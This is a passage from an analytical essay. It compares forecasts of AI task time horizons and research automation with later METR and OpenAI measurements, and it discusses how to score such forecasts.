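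Repeated forecasts about one trend also make the record look larger than it is. Suppose a trend lasts 20 years and an agency predicts every year that it will stop within twelve months. The agency will be wrong 19 times and right once, while someone who always predicts another year of growth will be right 19 times and miss only the final year, when a warning would have been most useful. Any trend that lasted 20 years would produce the same score, so the score adds no information beyond the trend's length.

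### Scoring the forecasts of time horizons

METR's trend can now be checked against later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, the best system would have reached about 3.2 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out almost a year later. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long.

Part of this gap arose because METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Reducing the 12 hours by the same factor gives 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast. The forecast was also below 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. So the trend of doubling every seven months was too slow, although a miss of this size is not unusual by the rough standard from technology costs. METR had noticed a faster pace among 2024 systems, a doubling every 143 days, which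 would have given a forecast of a little over 5 hours.

The METR staff member who writes for Planned Obsolescence made a more careful forecast on 14 January 2026, expecting a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The forecast was slightly above the long-run trend because growth might have sped up.

The writer abandoned that forecast within weeks, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The writer now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

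METR's November 2026 update reportedly put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, which is at the upper end of the January range and well below the revised forecast. The comparison is approximate because METR used longer and more open-ended tasks for the update and may still measure a stronger system before the end of the year. But on present evidence, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the revision was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The writer changed the forecast substantially because of the 12-hour measurement, despite knowing that it was very noisy.

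Simply extrapolating the recent pace would have been more accurate than either. METR's figures at the end of 2025 gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. Extended from Claude Opus 4.5, that rate gives a time horizon of 32 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The short, recent window predicted better than the long one, whereas long windows usually predict technology costs better. But the better window is easy to pick in hindsight, and in early 2026 people were also quoting doubling times as short as 45 days.

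### A forecast that progress would accelerate

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that time horizons would grow superexponentially. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, commenters in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% by the end of the month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published, so it had risen roughly half as much as predicted.

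Another commenter compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon with the scenario's chart. The chart projected 4 hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The commenter called this gap strong evidence against superexponential growth and didn't see how any model could close it that year. None did, but Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

That delay fits the AI Futures Project's own grading, which put actual progress at about 65–75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the nine months from April to December 2025 would take twelve to fourteen months. By November 2026, according to Naam, the scenario had AI systems completing tasks that take people months, while METR's update found they could complete tasks that take people about a week. The gap between a forecast and actual progress widens when the forecast curve steepens faster.

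| Forecast | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days, for February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026, for the end of the year | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| Planned Obsolescence, February 2026, for the end of the year | more than 100 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon for the end of 2025 | 4 hours | 4 hours in early 2026 |

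The original exponential rose too slowly, and the superexponential scenario rose too fast. The single logistic curve of Ge and colleagues, which had a ceiling of about 200 minutes, was the least accurate.

Several other forecasts were also too low. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave this a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that researchers had predicted models answering without written reasoning could pass a 7-minute horizon by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026.

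These forecasts all cover roughly the same few years, in which developers learned to train models to reason. One surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once, so they shouldn't each count as separate evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. A slowdown would likewise make many forecasts too high. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November 2026, about 110 days, is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't appeared, but the forecast covers another year.

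On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected dates for general AI have at times moved later, but these revisions don't show whether the earlier forecasts were right. Nobody can score the dates until such a system exists or the dates pass.

### Forecasts of what the numbers would bring

A forecaster can predict a measurement well and still be wrong about its consequences. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the trend, warned that it was unclear how the rapid improvement corresponded to real-world impact. At the time, AI systems couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

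In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Someone who had predicted the index perfectly would still have been wrong to infer that its leaders could do an Epoch employee's job.

OpenAI's November figures are more encouraging for people who extrapolate. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents now do better on these longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task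 they can complete about a quarter of the time has more than doubled in roughly eight months.

That is close to or faster than METR's original seven-month pace, but it may be slower than the recent pace on METR's own tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The averages also combine very different success rates, with the agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

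Naam judges *AI 2027* much more harshly against OpenAI's work than against METR's tasks. He calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by more than 100-fold, though he acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned such a gap could exist. At the recent pace of progress, a factor of 100 would make the scenario about two years early, or more if the gap is growing, as Naam thinks it is.

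Some forecasts of AI's consequences seem to have been too low. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. thezvi puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though time horizons had fallen behind that scenario.

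This result is harder to score than a time horizon because it depends on what caused the faster progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI. It concedes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, Greenblatt's forecast may have been roughly accurate.

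Planned Obsolescence also gave a 10% chance that AI systems would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed for either ideas or their implementation. That looks very unlikely now. In November, OpenAI's researchers said that the key ideas behind its latest models had still come mostly from people, and Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. But forecasters who gave 10% and 1% would both have expected full automation not to happen, and we would need many similar forecasts to tell which was better calibrated. If twenty independent events each had a 10% chance, there would be a 12% chance that none happened, compared with 82% if each had a 1% chance. AI research can be fully automated for the first time only once, so nobody will build up a track record of forecasting it.
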